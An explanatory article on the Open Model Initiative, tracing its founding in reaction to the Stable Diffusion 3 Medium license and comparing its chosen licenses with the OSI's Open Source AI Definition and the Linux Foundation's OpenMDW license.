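# The Open Model Initiative's licensing stance and its definition of an open model

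## The Stable Diffusion 3 license and the founding of the initiative

The companies Invoke, Civitai and Comfy Org formed the Open Model Initiative (OMI) in June 2024 as a coalition to train image-generating AI models that anyone could use, change and sell without permission or fees. Until then, all three had relied on models trained by other firms, especially the Stable Diffusion family from the British company Stability AI. Thirteen days before the initiative's launch, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3 Medium). The model's license required payment for commercial use and gave Stability AI claims over much of what people might build from the model. The founders developed their idea of an open model largely in reaction to those terms.

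### Base models and what people build on them

An image model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that turn a written prompt into a picture. SD3 Medium has about two billion. Training sets them by gradient descent, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Getty v Stability AI Appendix A* (2025) defines as following the steepest local slope down to the minimum of a cost function, a measure of the model's error. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can run the model on their own machine and train it further. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever the license allows people to do with them.

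A base model is trained from scratch on a large, general collection of images. Most people who make image models never train one, because it costs too much. Instead, they make a fine-tune by training somebody else's base model a little further on new images, perhaps a few hundred pictures of one product or in one style. A LoRA (short for "low-rank adaptation") does the same job with a much smaller file. It leaves the base weights unchanged and stores two thin tables for each large table of weights it adjusts. When the software runs the model, it multiplies the two thin tables together and adds the product, which has the same shape as the large table, to the base weights.

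A fine-tune is an altered copy of the base weights, and a LoRA does nothing without them, so anyone who uses either needs rights to the base model. A fine-tuner cannot grant rights that the base model's owner withheld. In its *FAQ for Non-Commercial and Professional Memberships*, Stability AI warned paying members that they could build products from its models, including fine-tunes, but that their customers might also need a membership if they received weights derived from those models. A permissive license avoids this problem because it allows use, change and sale for any purpose and requires little more than keeping the notices, while a restrictive license also limits every fine-tune, every LoRA and every product that contains one.

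### The June 2024 terms

Stability AI had let businesses use its earlier Stable Diffusion models for free, subject to a list of forbidden uses. In December 2023 it introduced a paid membership for its newer "core models". Personal use and research stayed free, while businesses paid $20 a month or negotiated an Enterprise price. By June 2024 the company was reportedly running out of cash and looking for a buyer, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024).

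Stability AI released SD3 Medium on 12 June. In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, it pitched the model to fine-tuners as the likely next standard among image models, small enough for home computers and quick to learn from small sets of new images. The Decoder's headline called the release open source. The newsletter item *More New Open Models* more exactly described Stability AI's weights as restricted and those of new Nvidia and Alibaba models as fully open.

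Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, after acknowledging on a Stability AI form that the model was for non-commercial use only unless they acquired a separate license. The free license, the Non-Commercial Research Community License, which Stability AI (2023) dated 6 December, covered research and non-commercial purposes and excluded any "production use". Users could post the model or a fine-tune for download, but they could not let third parties run either one through a hosted service, even with added features. Derivative works stayed under the same agreement, and anyone who distributed one had to include a copy of the agreement. The license also incorporated Stability AI's acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the company could update at any time.

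The license was revocable. It ended automatically if the user sued Stability AI for infringement over the model, and the company could end it for any breach. The user then had to "delete and cease use of" both the model and any derivative works, even though another clause gave users ownership of the derivative works they made. For example, a studio that fine-tuned the model on its own characters would own the fine-tuned version but have to delete it if the license ended.

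Businesses needed the Creator License, which cost $20 a month. The Decoder reported that a company could buy it only if its yearly revenue and the investment it had raised were each below $1 million, and if fewer than 1 million people used its products each month. A startup that had raised $1 million therefore needed an Enterprise license, even if it had no sales. According to Stability AI's membership FAQ, members who cancelled could no longer use the models commercially or sell anything that had one embedded in it.

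The Creator License also capped output at 6,000 images a month. The cap drew complaints on the model's download page, in a discussion titled *LIcense is too limiting*, which a user named juang3d had opened by calling the model useless for serious work. One commenter pointed out that people often generate ten pictures to get one they want. At that rate, the quota yields about 600 finished pictures a month, or 20 a day, which is plenty for a hobbyist but few for a studio. Another asked how Stability AI meant to count images that people made on their own computers. But some commenters thought $20 was a small price for a business, given what such a model costs to train.

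### Models trained on SD3's images

Stability AI's terms reached further still, to models that contain none of SD3's weights. Civitai's lawyers found this when they reviewed the Creator License, according to Diffusion Digest's *Open Model Initiative Takes Shape, PixArt Joins Forces with NVIDIA* (2024), a weekly newsletter on image models. The point turns on how Stability AI defined a derivative work. The free license defined it just as broadly, and under that text the reasoning runs like this:

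1. A designer generates a batch of pictures with SD3 Medium. The pictures themselves are not derivative works, because the definition expressly leaves outputs out.
2. Somebody uses those pictures to train a different model, say a fine-tune of an older Stable Diffusion release, or a new base model. No part of SD3 goes into it.
3. Stability AI's definition nevertheless takes in any other model "based on or derived from the Model or the Model's output". The new model is therefore a derivative work of SD3.
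4. The free license allows only non-commercial use of derivative works. Anyone who wants to sell the new model, or use it in a business, has to pay Stability AI.
5. If the license ends, the deletion clause applies to the new model as well.

This reading of the text is sound. Stability AI (2024) kept the phrase when it revised the license that July, so it was not a drafting error. Some users also assumed that the images were derivative works. The definition excludes them, but making them for a business still required a paid license.

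It is less clear whether Stability AI could have collected such fees. The agreement bound people who used or distributed the model. Someone who gathered SD3 pictures from a public gallery may have done neither, so the company would have needed another legal ground for its claim. Copyright in the pictures would have been a weak ground, because Stability AI had told its members that they owned their outputs. But a company like Invoke or Civitai would still have been bound, because it would have accepted the agreement by offering SD3 to its users. Image collections also rarely record which model made which picture, so a firm that trained on images from the web could not easily show that its training data contained no SD3 output.

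Restrictions on training with a model's output were common by then. *More New Open Models* noted that the terms of many leading models prohibited it outright. Stability AI's version was milder in one way because it allowed the training, but it also claimed the resulting model. For people who publish models for others to build on, a claim that applies to each new user of the model is arguably worse than a ban that applies to one identifiable person.

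### Civitai's ban

Civitai, which runs the best-known site for sharing fine-tunes and LoRAs, temporarily banned SD3 and models based on it after a legal review, until Stability AI clarified the terms. Diffusion Digest summarized the reasons at the end of June, listing the definition of derivative works first. The lawyers also found that everyone who downloaded SD3 or a derivative needed their own membership, and that copying a model for use inside Civitai's platform would count as a download, even if the user never took possession of a file. If Stability AI gave notice that a model allegedly infringed a third party's rights, users would have to stop using it and remove it from the site. Unlike the non-commercial license, the Creator License did not specify who owned derivative works.

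Civitai's last reason was that Stability AI could change the Creator License unilaterally, with the new terms applying from the next 30-day renewal. A business that built on SD3 would depend on the goodwill of a company in financial trouble, and of whoever bought it. Commenters in the thread that juang3d started had the same worry and imagined a competitor acquiring Stability AI to block access to its models. This seems the strongest of Civitai's reasons, because Stability AI could not have resolved it by clarifying the terms. It would have needed to offer a license that the owner could not withdraw or rewrite.

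Within weeks, Stability AI conceded in its *License Update* that the commercial license had caused "confusion and concern" and replaced it with a more generous one. By then the three companies had announced their own project.

### The launch and the founders

The initiative began on 25 June 2024, though the date has to be inferred. FOSS Force's *Linux Foundation Announces ‘Open Model Initiative’ to Promote Openly Licensed AI Models* (2024) pointed out that the release on Invoke's website is undated, and the copy that Civitai (2024) posted is dated 26 June. But Civitai's copy also has an update labelled 26 June that links to a set of questions and answers, where the founders said the launch had happened "yesterday".

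The founders did not mention Stability AI in the launch text. They criticized the "restrictive, non-commercial license agreements" of recent image and video models for limiting people's ownership of new work, and promised models that would be "true open source", capable and ethical. SiliconANGLE's *Linux Foundation’s latest initiative aims to promote ‘irrevocable’ open-source AI models* (2024) explicitly linked the initiative to SD3 and reported that the founders had pointed to its license. The article wrongly added that SD3 had previously been free and open. Only its predecessors had been free for businesses; SD3 Medium's weights carried the restrictions from release. The founders objected to SD3's license but not its design, and reported in the follow-up that Comfy Org was inclined to base the new model on an improved version of SD3's architecture.

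Each founder had a commercial reason to want a free base model, and they were fairly open about it, writing that their business models supported open research. Invoke sells image-generation software to professional studios. Many of these studios earn more than $1 million a year, so they would have had to negotiate an Enterprise license before using SD3 at work. The studios also had the most to lose from a deletion clause, since their fine-tunes contain their own characters and designs.

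The license affected Civitai in more ways. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* described a platform with millions of users and funding from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where people generated images as well as shared models. The free license barred hosted generation, and Civitai was probably too big for the Creator License. Its catalogue also depends on volunteers who train models and give them away, and they had little reason to do so if every commercial user then owed someone else a monthly fee.

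Comfy Org, the team behind ComfyUI, had the least direct stake. ComfyUI is a program that lets users connect the steps of image generation into a workflow on their own computers. It does not come with SD3, so the license placed no obligations on Comfy Org, but ComfyUI's usefulness depends on the models people are free to run on it.

None of this discredits the founders' case against the license, which is based on wording that anyone can check, but it does help explain their emphasis on businesses. When the Linux Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, took in the initiative on 12 August, it traced the founding to licensing decisions that "create barriers for enterprise adoption" and promised irrevocable licenses without deletion clauses or recurring costs. Each of these promises reverses a term of the SD3 licenses.

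By then, LAION, a nonprofit that compiles large image datasets for training, had left the coalition. The first version of the launch text listed it as a founding member, but it left at its own request a day later, after objections from the community. More than 100 volunteers had offered to help by that time, including AstraliteHeart, the creator of the popular PonyXL fine-tunes. Diffusion Digest found that community members' guesses at training costs ranged from $50,000 to more than $300,000, and the founders had only verbal offers of computing power.

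Later in 2024 the initiative moved within the Linux Foundation to LF AI & Data, the branch for open source AI, which admitted it as a "Sandbox" project. Zhipeng Huang, who chairs the initiative's technical steering committee, calls its current stage Phase II. The committee now includes developers from the Chinese technology company Tencent and researchers from New York University.

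## What the initiative meant by an open model

In the launch text that Civitai posted, the founders required any model they supported to be "true open source", "capable" and "ethical". Only the first criterion directly concerns the license. It called for a permissive license approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which reviews open source licenses, and for development "with open and transparent principles". "Capable" meant a competitive model that artists could adapt and extend, though the founders set no benchmark. "Ethical" meant dealing with "major, substantiated complaints" about base models that refer to artists and other people without their consent.

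The launch text does not explain what open and transparent development would involve. In August 2024 the Linux Foundation added a few specifics: a "transparent dataset", fine-tuning scripts and a community-led steering committee. The announcement does not specify whether a transparent dataset means publishing the training images or only describing them. In a podcast interview, Open Source Data's *Open Source AI and Copyright* (2025), Invoke's chief executive, Kent Keirsey, argued for at least a description. Keirsey said that people who receive only the weights, and learn nothing about how the developer built and captioned the dataset, cannot understand how the model works.

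### What OSI approval rules out

The OSI approves a license if it meets the Open Source Definition (OSD), a set of ten criteria for software licenses. The Open Source Initiative (2006), in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, gives a reason for each criterion. Four of them bear on the usual restrictions in model licenses:

- **Persons and groups (criterion 5).** A license may not discriminate against any person or group. A revenue threshold does, because companies above a certain income get worse terms than everyone else.
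- **Fields of endeavor (criterion 6).** A license may not stop people from using the program in a particular field, and the OSI's own examples are business and genetic research. This rules out non-commercial licenses. It also rules out use-based restrictions, including an acceptable use policy that the license makes binding.
- **Fees (criterion 1).** A license may not demand a royalty when somebody sells the software as part of a larger package.
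- **Further licenses (criterion 7).** Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without having to sign anything else. An owner therefore cannot require a fine-tuner's customers to buy memberships of their own, as Stability AI did with SD3.

The rule against restricting use applies even to well-intentioned restrictions. The JSON License, for example, is not on the OSI's list. It consists of the MIT License, a short and very common software license, plus one sentence requiring people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a commentary on the license's wording, treats that sentence as the classic example of a bad customization.

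The initiative stated only part of what it meant by an open model. In its launch text, it promised models "free of restrictive licensing terms that limit the use of these models" and criticized non-commercial licenses, but it did not mention revenue thresholds or acceptable use policies. The founders' choice of an OSI-approved license rules out both, whether or not they considered this.

FOSS Force wrote in August 2024 that such licenses did not exist yet, and guessed that the initiative would submit one of its own to the OSI. This was true only of licenses written specifically for AI, since the OSI had approved general software licenses long before. The founders had already said in June that they intended to use one of those.

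### The August 2024 commitments

The Linux Foundation's promises of irrevocable licenses and no deletion clauses went beyond the launch criterion, at least on paper. None of the OSD's ten criteria mentions revocation or deletion, so OSI approval alone does not rule out either.

The promise of no "recurring costs for access" adds little to a permissive license. Such a license lets the owner charge for a copy, but any buyer may then give copies away, so the owner cannot sustain a monthly fee for access to the weights. Civitai, or anyone else, could still charge people to run an open model on its servers.

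Later in 2024, LF AI & Data repeated the commitments but wrote "permanent" where the Linux Foundation had written "irrevocable". Lawyers distinguish a perpetual license, which has no end date, from an irrevocable one, which the owner cannot withdraw. "Permanent" could mean either, and a studio that builds its characters into a fine-tune needs a license that is both perpetual and irrevocable.

### The licenses it named

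A day after the launch, the Open Model Initiative answered questions on Reddit and wrote that it had "mostly settled between an MIT or Apache 2 license". The documentation of its code repository, *Data Pipeline*, instead assigns Apache 2.0 to the source code and the Community Data License Agreement – Permissive, Version 2.0 (CDLA-Permissive 2.0) to the "model parameters, weights, and metadata". The documentation is undated and doesn't explain the change.

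All three licenses are permissive, and none contains a deletion clause, a revenue threshold or a use-based restriction. They differ in the protection they give a user against the owner.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | CDLA-Permissive 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Software | Software | Data |
| On the OSI's list in June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contains the word "irrevocable" | No | Yes | No |
| Patent license | Unclear | Yes, but it ends if the user sues over patents in the work | None stated |
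| Duties when sharing a copy | Include the copyright notice and license text | Include the license, keep notices, mark changed files | Make the license text available |
| Terms on outputs | None | None | No restrictions on "Results" |

Only Apache 2.0 explicitly keeps the August promise. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), from a catalogue of standard licenses, grants a copyright license that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The grant is subject to the license's conditions, so someone who removes the notices cannot rely on it, but the owner cannot end it at will.

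The text in SPDX's *MIT License* contains neither word. It also doesn't give the owner any right to withdraw the permission, but an owner might be able to do so anyway. That depends partly on whether public licenses of this kind are contracts or one-way permissions, and *The MIT License, Line by Line* reports that lawyers disagree about this. In general, an owner can withdraw a one-way permission more easily than a promise in a contract. The risk to users is probably small, but the initiative had promised to remove it.

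Using a patented method, such as a way of running a neural network, can infringe the patent even if nobody has copied any code. A company could therefore give away a model and then sue people for using its patented method. Apache 2.0 prevents this by having contributors license any of their patents that their contributions necessarily infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the work itself infringes a patent, loses the patent license but keeps the copyright license.

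The MIT License does not make clear whether it grants a patent license. *The MIT License, Line by Line* points out that permission to "use" and "deal in" the software suggests that it does, since "use" is a term in US patent law. But most of the other verbs come from copyright law or ordinary speech, and the copyright holder who grants the permission may not own the relevant patents.

CDLA-Permissive 2.0 gives users the least explicit protection against the owner. The Linux Foundation's *Community Data License Agreement* is about a page long and mentions neither patents nor revocation. Its one advantage over the software licenses is that it places no restriction on "Results", which it defines as anything a person obtains "by computational analysis of Data", including machine learning models. If the weights count as data, a new model trained on their output is arguably a result, and free of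 all obligations. Stability AI had claimed such models as derivative works of SD3.

A fine-tune is harder to classify because it is both a modified copy of the data and the result of a computation. The classification makes little difference, because the only duty is to pass on the license text, and that applies to modified copies but not to results.

### Why a data license for weights

CDLA-Permissive 2.0 was not listed in the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Approved Licenses* in June 2026. The repository's plan for the weights, the part of a model that people most need rights to, therefore departed from the launch criterion. The Linux Foundation did not claim OSI approval for the license, but said in its *Permissive Version 2.0 FAQ* that it believed the license met the Open Definition, a separate standard for open data and content. LF AI & Data was still promising an OSI-approved license when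 it admitted the initiative.

The departure is reasonable because software licenses fit weights awkwardly. Apache 2.0 applies to a "work of authorship", and MIT to "software and associated documentation files". Weights are calculated by an automatic process rather than written by programmers, and it is doubtful that copyright covers them. In the talk *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, Osborne (2025) states that nobody can copyright or patent weights, but on a later slide calls them only "likely uncopyrightable". If copyright doesn't cover weights, a copyright license grants permission that nobody needed, and its conditions are hard to enforce.

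Other rights may still apply. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, lists database rights and trade secrets, which vary by country and which neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 mentions. Osborne and White both work for the Linux Foundation, which promotes its own model license, OpenMDW, so they have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives. But the wording of the licenses shows the mismatch. Apache 2.0, for example, defines source as the "preferred form for making modifications". For a fine-tuner that means the weights, but someone retraining the model from scratch would need the dataset and the training code.

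A data license avoids some of these problems. CDLA-Permissive 2.0 defines data as whatever material the recipient receives under the agreement, which includes a file of numbers. It is also an agreement between provider and recipient, so it depends less on whether copyright exists. Osborne's classification of the parts of a model also puts the parameters under data. The initiative may simply have followed its host's practice, since the Linux Foundation publishes the CDLA licenses.

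CDLA-Permissive 2.0 is still an imperfect fit for models. The Linux Foundation wrote it for people who share datasets, and its FAQ describes a trained model as normally a result of the data, not the data itself. Most developers who want an OSI-approved license for a model have instead used one written for software, which also fits models imperfectly. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that Apache 2.0 is the most common OSI-approved license among models, followed by MIT.

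The change would have mattered little to ordinary users, who could have done the same things with the weights under any of the three licenses. It would have mattered more to a cautious company, which would have lost the word "irrevocable" and the express patent license in Apache 2.0. The initiative could have both met its launch criterion and kept its August promise by using Apache 2.0 throughout.

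### Limits in training

The "ethical" criterion was a limit on what the model would learn, and the founders did not propose to write it into the license. In the question-and-answer post they listed three abilities that the base model should lack:

- recognizing the names of artists who had not consented, so that a prompt could call up one artist's body of work
- generating the likeness of people who had not consented
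- producing child sexual abuse material

An image model learns from captions which words go with which pictures. If no caption names a certain artist, the model may still learn the artist's style from the pictures, but typing the name will not produce it. The founders' wording suggests that they meant to remove artists' names, but not necessarily their work. The Open Model Initiative's launch text on Reddit supports this reading, since it called for "recognizing training activities as fair use", the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Civitai's copy has only "recognizing fair use", which commits the founders to less. For child abuse material, they planned the blunter method of leaving pictures of children out of the datasets as a general rule.

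The founders had little choice but to put these limits in the model instead of the license. A license that forbade people to imitate living artists would have been a use-based restriction, and the OSI could not have approved it. Leaving an ability out of the weights places no conditions on the user, so it is compatible with any license. It is also a weaker protection, because anyone can train the missing ability back in. A LoRA trained on a small set of pictures can teach a model one artist's style or one person's face, and under a permissive license the initiative could not object. Criminal law and people's rights in their own likeness would still apply, since no license can waive them.

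Many people in the image-model community objected for the opposite reason. Diffusion Digest reported fears that talk of "safety" and "ethics" would lead to a heavily censored model and hamper artistic expression. Some commenters also argued that open models would not be viable if developers needed permission to train models on public images.

The founders replied that these abilities "don't belong in a base foundation model designed to serve everyone". They said users could make their own decisions about values when they fine-tuned the model, and would be responsible for them. They also said they did not intend to block sexual content in general and would explore tools for referring to a style without an artist's name.

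This is a good answer for artists and likenesses, because a single style or face is easy to add. It is less convincing for children. A dataset without them also lacks family scenes and much of what a picture-book illustrator draws, and a fine-tuner would need far more material to restore such a broad subject. The founders evidently thought the loss was acceptable. The objection about permission seems misdirected, because the founders asked for consent to the use of names and likenesses but did not propose to seek it before training on a picture.

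### What the initiative released

In its August announcement, the Linux Foundation said the initiative would build a dataset, complete a test model for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and release an alpha version with fine-tuning scripts by the end of 2024.

The initiative's public pages had no such model a year and a half after that deadline. In June 2026, the *Open Model Initiative* page on Hugging Face listed one model, SVQVAE, last updated in July 2025. The name suggests a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a grid of codes and reconstructs them. An image generator can use one as a component, but the autoencoder does not turn prompts into pictures by itself.

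The same page listed six datasets. One was an initial test set of about 120,000 entries from September 2024, and four others, last updated in August 2025, had names such as "photography" and "digital-art". In April 2026, the GitHub page for the Open Model Initiative's *Data Pipeline* still read "No releases published", meaning that the code was available to inspect but nobody had packaged a finished version. The initiative has therefore never had to apply its license plan to a finished base model.

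The initiative also attracted fewer contributors than the early rush of volunteers suggested. The Linux Foundation's *Generative Art Engines* page, which tracks activity on open source projects, lists 46 contributors from nine organizations, compared with more than 11,000 contributors for ComfyUI. Adobe (2025) announced in October that Invoke's team had joined its Firefly Foundry group, which develops AI tools for businesses. Keirsey had been the initiative's most prominent spokesperson.

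The second phase has different aims. Huang credits the first phase with setting up working groups on machine learning and data, but does not mention a model. None of the new steering committee members Huang lists comes from Invoke, Civitai or Comfy Org.

The first project of the new phase is the ImageGen SpeedRun, in which contributors compete to train a model to a fixed standard in the shortest time and publish their methods so that others can improve on them. The committee also plans a shared benchmark registry and "recipes", which are reproducible instructions for every step from preparing data to running the finished model. The scope has widened from image generation to models that handle several kinds of media, with tasks such as reading documents and reasoning about video.

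Huang still describes openly licensed models as part of the initiative's vision, but does not name a license or set a date for a base model. Recipes and benchmarks cost much less to produce than a base model. Whoever trains a model from one of the recipes will choose that model's license.

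## The Open Source AI Definition and where the initiative stood on it

When the founders promised an OSI-approved license in June 2024, the OSI had a standard for software licenses but none for AI. It published the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) that October. The definition covers what a developer releases as well as the terms of release, so a model can fail to meet it even with a license the founders would have accepted.

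### What the definition requires

Under OSAID, an AI system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it without asking permission. People expect the same four freedoms of open source software, but it is less obvious what someone needs in hand to exercise them on a model. The Open Source Definition requires source code in the "preferred form" for making changes, which for software means the text that programmers edit. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer to what that form was for an AI system, so the OSI worked one out with volunteers. They arrived at three requirements:

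- **Weights.** The developer must release them under "OSI-approved terms". The OSI avoided the word "license" here because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights, and some other legal instrument may do the job. Whatever the instrument, it must secure all four freedoms.
- **Code.** This includes the software that turned raw material into a training set and the software that trained the model, both under OSI-approved licenses. Open source programs don't have to come with a compiler, because compilers are standardized. Training code is not, so OSAID requires it.
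- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

"Substantially equivalent" is a looser test than "identical", which is sensible because even a model's own developers struggle to repeat a training run exactly. But OSAID doesn't specify how close the second system must be to the first. "Skilled person" is a legal term for someone with the current knowledge and experience to do the job.

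How much of the data itself a developer must hand over depends on what the law allows. The Open Source Initiative distinguishes four classes, shown here with examples from image models:

| Class of data | Example | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Photographs under a license that allows copying and changes | The data |
| Public | Pictures that anyone can view on a website | Full details of where to find them |
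| Obtainable | A stock photo library that charges for access | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Hospital scans of identifiable patients | A detailed description of the data and how the developer collected it |

OSAID neither requires nor forbids developers to limit what a model can do. The founders of the Open Model Initiative could have removed artists' names from the captions, as they planned, and still qualified. But they would have had to publish the code that removed the names, and anyone with the pictures and enough computing power could then have trained a model without that step.

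### The founders' standard compared

The founders' launch criterion was much easier to check. Anyone can look up a license on the OSI's list, whereas deciding whether a dataset description is detailed enough takes expertise and some judgment. The OSI does not make that judgment for anyone, because it reviews legal documents rather than individual AI systems. On data, the founders offered only the phrase "open and transparent principles" and, from August 2024, the promise of a "transparent dataset". That went further than OSAID if it meant publishing every image, but was roughly equivalent if it meant a thorough description. The datasets the initiative later put on Hugging Face suggest that it meant to publish at least some of the material.

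There is little sign of contact between the Open Model Initiative and the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The OSI was already drafting its definition when the Open Model Initiative joined the Linux Foundation, and FOSS Force guessed that the new group would take part. The OSI's *Endorser organizations* page lists well over a hundred statements of support, from organizations such as Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Common Crawl, which archives the web. None comes from the Open Model Initiative, its three founding companies or the Linux Foundation. However, a missing endorsement is weak evidence of disagreement, and Invoke's chief executive held a view close to the OSI's.

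Keirsey complained on the Open Source Data podcast in February 2025 that weights alone do not let users understand a model, and gave the example of captioning. Two developers could train image models on the same pictures, but if one used captions that name the lens and the lighting and the other used captions that name only the subject, their models would respond to different prompts. OSAID would require both developers to publish the code that prepared their datasets. Keirsey's remark concerns the freedom to study a model and doesn't commit the initiative to releasing the pictures.

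An image model whose weights are under Apache 2.0, but whose developer reveals nothing about the training data, meets the license half of the founders' criterion and clearly fails OSAID. It arguably fails the transparency half of the founders' criterion too, but they never explained what that half required. When OSI volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did not pass, although its weights were under Apache 2.0. A studio that only wants to fine-tune such a model and sell the results may not care about the missing information, but artists would not learn whether the developer had trained on their work.

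i1, an image model from 2026, has public data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Those are the parts OSAID requires, so under an OSI-approved license for code and weights a release like this should satisfy both standards. Publishing the parts is not enough without the license. The volunteers thought that the language model BLOOM and the coding model StarCoder2 would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed as they were, though the Open Source Initiative calls these results a learning exercise and not certifications.

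A model with complete documentation but weights licensed only for non-commercial use fails both standards, because businesses may not use it. It fails even though a researcher could learn far more from it than from the Apache-licensed model with secret data.

The initiative's plan to license its weights under CDLA-Permissive 2.0 would also have failed OSAID, but only because the OSI has not formally approved that license, which appears to grant all four freedoms.

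### Should developers have to release the training data?

Critics of OSAID object mainly that it lets developers withhold some training data. They argue that a model comes from its data much as a program comes from its source code, so people without the data cannot fully inspect or reproduce the model.

The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison between training data and source code. People write the Linux kernel line by line, and anyone can rebuild the same program from that code. A model acquires its abilities during training, in ways its developers often cannot predict, and people who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the dataset. The volunteers who analyzed existing systems found the training and data-processing code more useful for modification than the data.

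The OSI's other argument is legal. The law often lets a developer train on material but not share it, as with medical records. Even "public domain" means different things in different countries, so a developer who is confident that using a picture is legal at home may be unable to promise the same to a user abroad. If OSAID required all the data, the OSI argues, open source AI would shrink to a niche while proprietary developers trained on everything. Users who dislike the withheld data can retrain on the part that is available.

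For image models, the comparison of training data to source code is only partly persuasive. Somebody making a LoRA needs the base weights and their own pictures, but not the original dataset. Somebody who wants to remove a kind of picture from the base model, or find out if their own work is in it, needs at least a list of the training pictures. OSAID does require a list for pictures on the open web, but the Open Source Initiative concedes that such lists become less useful as pages disappear. A developer could also call data unshareable just to avoid embarrassment, and the OSI would not investigate.

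The legal argument is stronger, and it fits the initiative's position especially well. The founders regarded training as fair use, but even if courts agree, that would not give the initiative permission to republish the millions of other people's pictures it trained on. A rule that required releasing the full dataset would have limited the initiative to pictures that were openly licensed or that it had paid for on terms that allowed resharing, which would have made it harder to train the "capable" model it had promised.

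Some of OSAID's supporters share part of the critics' concern. The Open Source Business Alliance, a German industry association, wrote in its endorsement that fully open datasets would be an even better foundation. Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was glad that the definition at least requires the complete code for data processing, which Liang called the main driver of model quality.

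A year after the release, FOSS Force asked two early critics whether they had changed their minds, and neither had. Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, would rather define openness separately for software, data and models, because each involves different rights. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, pointed out that companies still call restricted models open source. The Open Source Initiative's *What's Open Source AI?* listed stopping this as one of the definition's purposes. Perens is right that the definition has not stopped it, but this is a failure of enforcement, and a stricter definition would have been just as hard to enforce.

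### The Linux Foundation's license for models

The initiative's host had meanwhile developed the Model Openness Framework, which grades releases by how many of their parts are available and under what terms. According to LF AI & Data, the framework recommends OSI-approved licenses for code, Creative Commons licenses for documents and open data licenses, such as CDLA-Permissive 2.0, for data. It counts weights and model metadata as data. The initiative's repository divides a model between licenses in almost the same way, so the framework is very likely why the initiative dropped its early plan to use MIT or Apache 2.0 for everything.

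Mike Dolan, who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programs, told the OSI's license-review mailing list that academic researchers who tried to follow the framework found it hard to work out which license applied to which part of a release (*For Approval*, Dolan 2026). In 2025 the foundation and its PyTorch Foundation published OpenMDW ("Open Model, Data and Weights"), a single permissive license for a whole release.

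OpenMDW is nearly as short as the MIT License. It lets people "deal in" the materials without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, so it should work whichever of these turns out to cover weights. Anyone who passes on a copy must keep the license text and the notices. It places no conditions on outputs, so a developer could train a rival model on them. Stability AI's 2024 terms had made such a model a derivative work. But OpenMDW does not contain the word "irrevocable", so it leaves the same doubt as the MIT License about whether it fulfills the initiative's August 2024 promise.

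Under version 1.0, the license also ends for a user who files a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent. Version 1.1, which the Linux Foundation (2026) released on 28 May, added copyright claims after feedback from corporate legal teams. Users who sue in response to a similar suit against them are exempt.

The addition matters more for image models than for most others. Suppose an illustrator fine-tunes a model released under OpenMDW-1.1, discovers that the base model can reproduce their drawings, and sues its developer, claiming that the weights infringe their copyright. The illustrator loses every right under the license, including the right to use the base weights in the fine-tune. Under Apache 2.0 the illustrator would have lost nothing, because its termination clause covers only patent suits. The free SD3 license, like OpenMDW-1.1, ended for users who sued over infringement.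 OpenMDW doesn't require anyone to delete a model, but that makes little practical difference to a studio with a fine-tune in production.

### The OSI's review

The Linux Foundation was calling OpenMDW "open source" before it had submitted the license to the OSI. Brian Behlendorf, who had earlier worked with the foundation, asked about this in June 2025, and Fontana (2025) forwarded his message to the drafters in *OpenMDW license*. Winslow (2025) replied for the foundation that it intended to submit the license but wanted to show wider use first.

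Dolan's submission of 13 August 2026 listed 19 Nvidia models under version 1.1 of the OpenMDW license and named ByteDance and IBM among the users of version 1.0. At the end of that month, cross (2026) counted 48 models and groups of releases from 12 publishers, including some for image and video generation, in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a post on the license's own website.

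The reviewers quickly raised the copyright trigger, under which a copyright claim ends the user's rights. Fontana (2026), a lawyer at Red Hat, brought it up within an hour of the submission, while welcoming the license's long-awaited arrival. The lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) asked why the drafters had extended the trigger beyond patents to copyright, but not to the database and trade secret rights that the license also grants. Simon Phipps (2026), a former OSI president writing in a private capacity, knew of no approved license with such a copyright trigger and argued that a license which takes away the freedom to run a program on those grounds "cannot assure software freedom".

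Dolan answered by citing the OCLC Research Public License 2.0, which the OSI had approved and Dolan considered comparable. A few days later, Dolan added that such objections belonged in a debate about amending the Open Source Definition. Dolan has a point, since none of the definition's ten criteria deals with termination. But the OSI's review rules, cited in another message in the thread, require a license both to conform to the definition and to provide software freedom, so a license can meet all ten criteria and still fail.

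Reviewers also disagreed about which standard to apply. McCoy Smith, an OSI board member in late 2025, held that AI licenses must meet both the Open Source Definition and OSAID. Fontana, whom Dolan quotes, objected to any looser test for AI because people can also use OpenMDW for ordinary software.

No license could satisfy OSAID by itself. Chestek observed that under OpenMDW the licensor chooses which parts of a model to include, so a developer may release the weights and keep the data and training code private. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, the foundation's 2025 account, nevertheless says that people can freely study models under the license. The license does permit this, but they would face the difficulty that Keirsey described. Like the founders' launch criterion, OpenMDW covers what people may do with the files they receive but lets the developer decide which files to release.

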